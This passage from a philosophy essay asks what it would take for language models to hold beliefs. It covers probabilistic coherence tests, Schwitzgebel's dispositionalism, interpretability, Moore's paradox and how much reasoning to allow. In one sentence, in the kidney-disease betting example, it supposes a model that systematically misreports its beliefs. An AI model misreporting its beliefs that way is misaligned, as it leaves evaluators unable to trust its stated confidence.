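In one of the Werewolf games, the model answers from the point of view of a player called Alex, who isn't a werewolf. Alex knows that two of the six other survivors are werewolves and that another is the seer, a player who can discover people's roles. "Jamie is a werewolf" therefore implies "Jamie is not the seer". Anyone who gives the first a probability of 0.6 should give the second at least 0.6. The six players' probabilities of being a werewolf should also add up to 2.

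Smolin and Wilder don't test either requirement. All 16 questions about a case concern the same event, and nothing in their statistical model links the degrees of belief for two events. It could assign 0.6 to Jamie's being a werewolf and 0.4 to Jamie's not being the seer, even though a werewolf can't be the seer. Smolin and Wilder come closest to a test with the thresholds. A probability of at least 33.3% is also at least 5%, so a language model that screens a patient when the threshold is 33.3% should also do so when it is 5%, but both thresholds apply to the same event.

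Researchers could easily extend the method by asking 16 questions about each proposition and comparing the estimated degrees of belief in p and q. The comparison would be informative only when the language model is fairly confident of p, since a degree of 0.1 for p allows anything from 0.1 to 1 for q. They would also have to estimate the two degrees separately. If they built into the statistical model the rule that the degree for q must be at least as high as the degree for p, it would attribute belief in q to any system that was confident of p, and a failure to infer q would show up only as poorer predictions.

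*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) proves the same rule for the probability that a model satisfies a formula, but the rule is guaranteed to hold only when both probabilities come from the same distribution. Two separate questions give two distributions, so the answers can break the rule.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) test a rule of this kind in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They pair a two-hop question, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", with an easier one, such as "In what year was Steven Spielberg born?" They collected 16 answers to each question from a Qwen reasoning model and measured its confidence as the share that agreed on the most common answer. The model should be at least as confident about the easier question, but it was less confident on 31.0% of the pairs. The figure was only 4.9% when they used the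 model's stated confidence, which was nearly always close to certainty for both answers.

The 31% probably overstates how often the model's beliefs conflict. "The director of *Jaws* was born in 1946" implies "Spielberg was born in 1946" only if Spielberg directed *Jaws*, and a model may doubt that. The most common answers to the two questions may also differ, in which case neither implies the other. Chance can also produce apparent conflicts, since each question was answered only 16 times. If a model had an 80% chance of answering "1946" to each question, that answer would appear more often in the first set of 16 than in the second about 41% of the time. The drops were often substantial, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. But Matta and colleagues point out that a violation can mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the spread of its answers doesn't reflect its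 uncertainty.

### The case for judging by behaviour

A coherent set of answers is enough for belief if belief depends only on what is easy to observe. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel defends a view of this kind, a form of dispositionalism in which conscious experience counts as well as behaviour.

Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine two friends, Trina and Jordan, who both find plaid dungarees hideous. Both would refuse to wear them and would think less of the taste of anyone who did, but their minds work very differently. We could say that Trina "believes" the dungarees are hideous and Jordan "schmelieves" it. We would then need a third word for what they have in common, and we would use that word most, because we mainly want to know what people will do, feel and infer. Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" has always meant what this third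 word would mean, or should have.

Nobody yet knows whether a model has conscious experiences, so he introduces *belief\**, which doesn't require them. A model believes\* P if it consistently affirms P when asked, uses P where it is relevant, and rarely denies P or anything that straightforwardly follows from it. If P and its other beliefs\* straightforwardly imply some Q that matters to what it is writing, it should also often assert Q or enter a state that makes Q easier to assert later. Believing\* P therefore includes drawing consequences from it. The word "straightforwardly" limits how much effort this may take, and he deliberately leaves that limit vague.

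In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in the right order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that models at the time didn't generally meet his conditions, although they did well with common knowledge such as the capital of France. The results for GPT-5.6 Terra suggest that newer models are more consistent, at least when they make single decisions.

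Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers need behavioural evidence even to interpret what they find inside a network. They use Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a proposition and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and plan a defence on that assumption, without believing it. A similar acceptance-like state in a network could be fairly coherent and guide output across many subjects, so it could largely meet the four standards for a belief-like representation. To tell belief from acceptance, researchers have to change the situation. A belief should respond to evidence but not to changes in the stakes, whereas what someone accepts can depend on the stakes.

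Friedman and Duede take an example from neuroscience. Scientists had studied weakly electric fish by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that such signals were mostly communication and that prey produces much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed in earlier experiments.

Smolin and Wilder's questions include a small test for acceptance, because they vary how bad a missed case is, from 2 to 19 times as bad as a needless screening. GPT-5.6 Terra's decision thresholds stayed fairly close to the ones implied by these ratios, as we would expect if its underlying judgment hadn't changed with the stakes. This evidence is limited, since the stakes existed only in the prompt. Friedman and Duede would vary much more, including the model's instructions, its tools and how much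 of the conversation it can see. They think this could answer many practical questions about models without settling whether models have mental states.

### Different systems that give the same answers

The table network and the rule network gave the same answers to every question until someone deleted a belief. Language models could also give the same answers to every test question but differ under other conditions.

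One such condition is time. Suppose two models give the right answer to "q?" after a page of reasoning, but only one has stored q. If both have to answer immediately, the one that hasn't stored q may fail. Smolin and Wilder wouldn't see this difference because they prompt models to reason first. Another condition is wording. When Matta and colleagues reworded factual questions, the model's confidence, measured from repeated answers, changed by 0.163 on average. The two models in the example may also respond differently to new information, as the two networks do to a correction.

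Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, studied sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. Like people, the 12 models they tested mostly judged such sentences less acceptable than ordinary sentences but more acceptable than contradictions. Paraphrasing the sentences didn't make them more acceptable. The models also accepted a sentence much more often when a pupil was reading the first half from a worksheet, so they weren't just reacting to the wording.

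To find out whether the models were reasoning about what the speaker believed, the researchers asked which sentences a speaker could say in various states of mind and, separately, which states of mind a speaker of each sentence could be in. The two sets of answers were inconsistent. The models said that someone who disbelieved p despite good evidence for it would deny p, but when given the sentence "p, but I don't believe that", they said such a person could be the speaker. In their written reasoning, they often named the paradox and applied a rule about it. This and the inconsistency suggest that the models hadn't worked out their judgments from what a speaker would say.

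A defender of superficialism can point out that more questions revealed this difference. Speed, wording and response to correction are also part of behaviour. So these cases count against relying on a fixed set of answers, but not against defining belief by everything a system would do. But nobody can test everything a system would do, and evidence about the system's internals can suggest which untested behaviour to check.

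Asking the same question in many contexts helps only in part. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a model's knowledge as a set of basic statements, and uses the consistency of an answer across contexts to estimate whether those statements imply it. But a model can be equally consistent about a stored answer and a derived one. And if it can't derive something its knowledge implies, its answers may be inconsistent, so the method would wrongly suggest that its knowledge doesn't imply it. The method is therefore a better guide to what a model can derive than to what its knowledge implies.

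### Several interpretations of the same behaviour

A system has a *quasi-belief* as long as a suitable interpretation of its behaviour attributes the belief to it. Another problem with this standard is that more than one interpretation may be suitable. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might fit an agent's behaviour equally well, even if we assume the agent is rational. Chalmers's log would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up this approach to belief or justify stricter constraints on interpretation.

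In the bets about kidney disease, for example, one model gives the disease a probability of 15% and weighs gaining and losing a point equally. Another gives it 30% but weighs losing a point twice as heavily as gaining one. Both will decline bets that gain two or four points and accept bets that gain nine or nineteen. Smolin and Wilder separate such cases by assuming that the probability a model states is, on average, its degree of belief. This is reasonable, but it would give the wrong result for a model that systematically misreported its beliefs.

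If a proposition p implies another proposition q, even all of a model's answers may not show whether it believes both or believes only p and will infer q when asked.

Representationalists think the evidence needed to decide such cases is inside the system. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that carry information about the world and affect what they write. They are less sure that models have beliefs, because small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. A possible explanation is that the model has stable beliefs but doesn't always state them, which would be hard to establish from its answers. They think representationalists have an easier task than interpretationists, because we have limited behavioural evidence about models but "perfect internal access" to them.

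Someone could read every number in a network without knowing what the numbers represent, and Friedman and Duede doubt that current methods are enough to find out. Access to the numbers can still settle some cases that answers leave open, since swapping an intermediate item can show that the network was deriving q. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that an internal state has to guide behaviour in a stable way to count as a belief, so their standard requires behavioural tests too. They would disagree most clearly with Schwitzgebel about a system that behaved exactly like a believer but had no suitable internal representations.

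### How much reasoning to allow

Anyone who judges a model's beliefs by its answers has to say how much the model may write before answering, because models combine facts correctly more often when they can reason in writing first. Chalmers's log needed a limit on computation for the same reason.

Reasoning also varies from one attempt to the next, so a model with a given reasoning limit reaches q with some probability. Suppose a model never answers q correctly when it has to answer at once, but does so in 6 of 16 attempts with 200 tokens of reasoning and in 15 of 16 with 2,000. Saying either that it believes q or that it doesn't would leave out most of this. Schwitzgebel's conditions require only that a model "commonly" state such consequences. This model does so with 2,000 tokens, doesn't without reasoning, and is an in-between case with 200.

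More reasoning can also remove beliefs. A model that first believes Jamie is a werewolf may work out what this implies about an earlier vote, find that the vote doesn't match, and drop the belief. The set D(S, k) introduced at the beginning can only grow as k increases, because it starts from a fixed set of stored propositions and assumes that the system makes no mistakes. A real model can stop believing p while working out its consequences, so attributing p to it also requires a limit on how much it reasons.

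Asking a model about a proposition q makes it consider q. Without the question, it may never do so, even with thousands of tokens available, if its task doesn't bring q up. Researchers can check this by giving the model a task in which q matters but leaving q out of the prompt. If the model uses q only when asked about it directly, its answers are a poor guide to how it will behave on its own.

### Everything computable from the model

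Almost anything could count as something a model knows if there is no limit on the effort spent getting an answer from it. Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, define a model's *explicit knowledge* as the questions it can answer correctly with reasonably high probability, such as how many legs ants have. Its *implicit knowledge* is every answer that an algorithm could compute from the probabilities the model assigns to texts.

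If a model can tell which chess moves are legal, it implicitly knows how to play perfect chess, because a program could use the model to search every possible continuation. If it can recognise a valid proof, it implicitly knows every theorem that has a proof it would recognise. If it can check whether a colouring gives linked points in a network different colours, it implicitly knows how to colour any network that can be coloured this way with three colours. For a network of 100 points, a program that tried every colouring might have to check 3^100 colourings, or about 5 × 10^47.

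Taken literally, the definition covers even more than closure, because an algorithm can ignore the model. A program that calculates the digits of pi would add them to the implicit knowledge of a model that had never learned anything about circles. Hongler and Emil avoid this by counting only "relevant" information. They use implicit knowledge to design games that test and improve models, and it helps that the definition covers far more than any model can output, but that breadth would make it a very poor definition of belief.

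They also note that the results of written reasoning could count as either kind of knowledge, because the model eventually states the answer, but only after an algorithm has run it many times. To distinguish the two kinds, an attribution would have to specify what directs the search as well as how long it may take. A model that reasons in writing chooses its own next step, but if a program has a model divide 2^67 − 1 by each odd number in turn, the program chooses every step. This search will find the factor 193,707,721 after about 97 million divisions. Nora could do each of these divisions too, but that is no reason to say that she already believes 193,707,721 is a factor.
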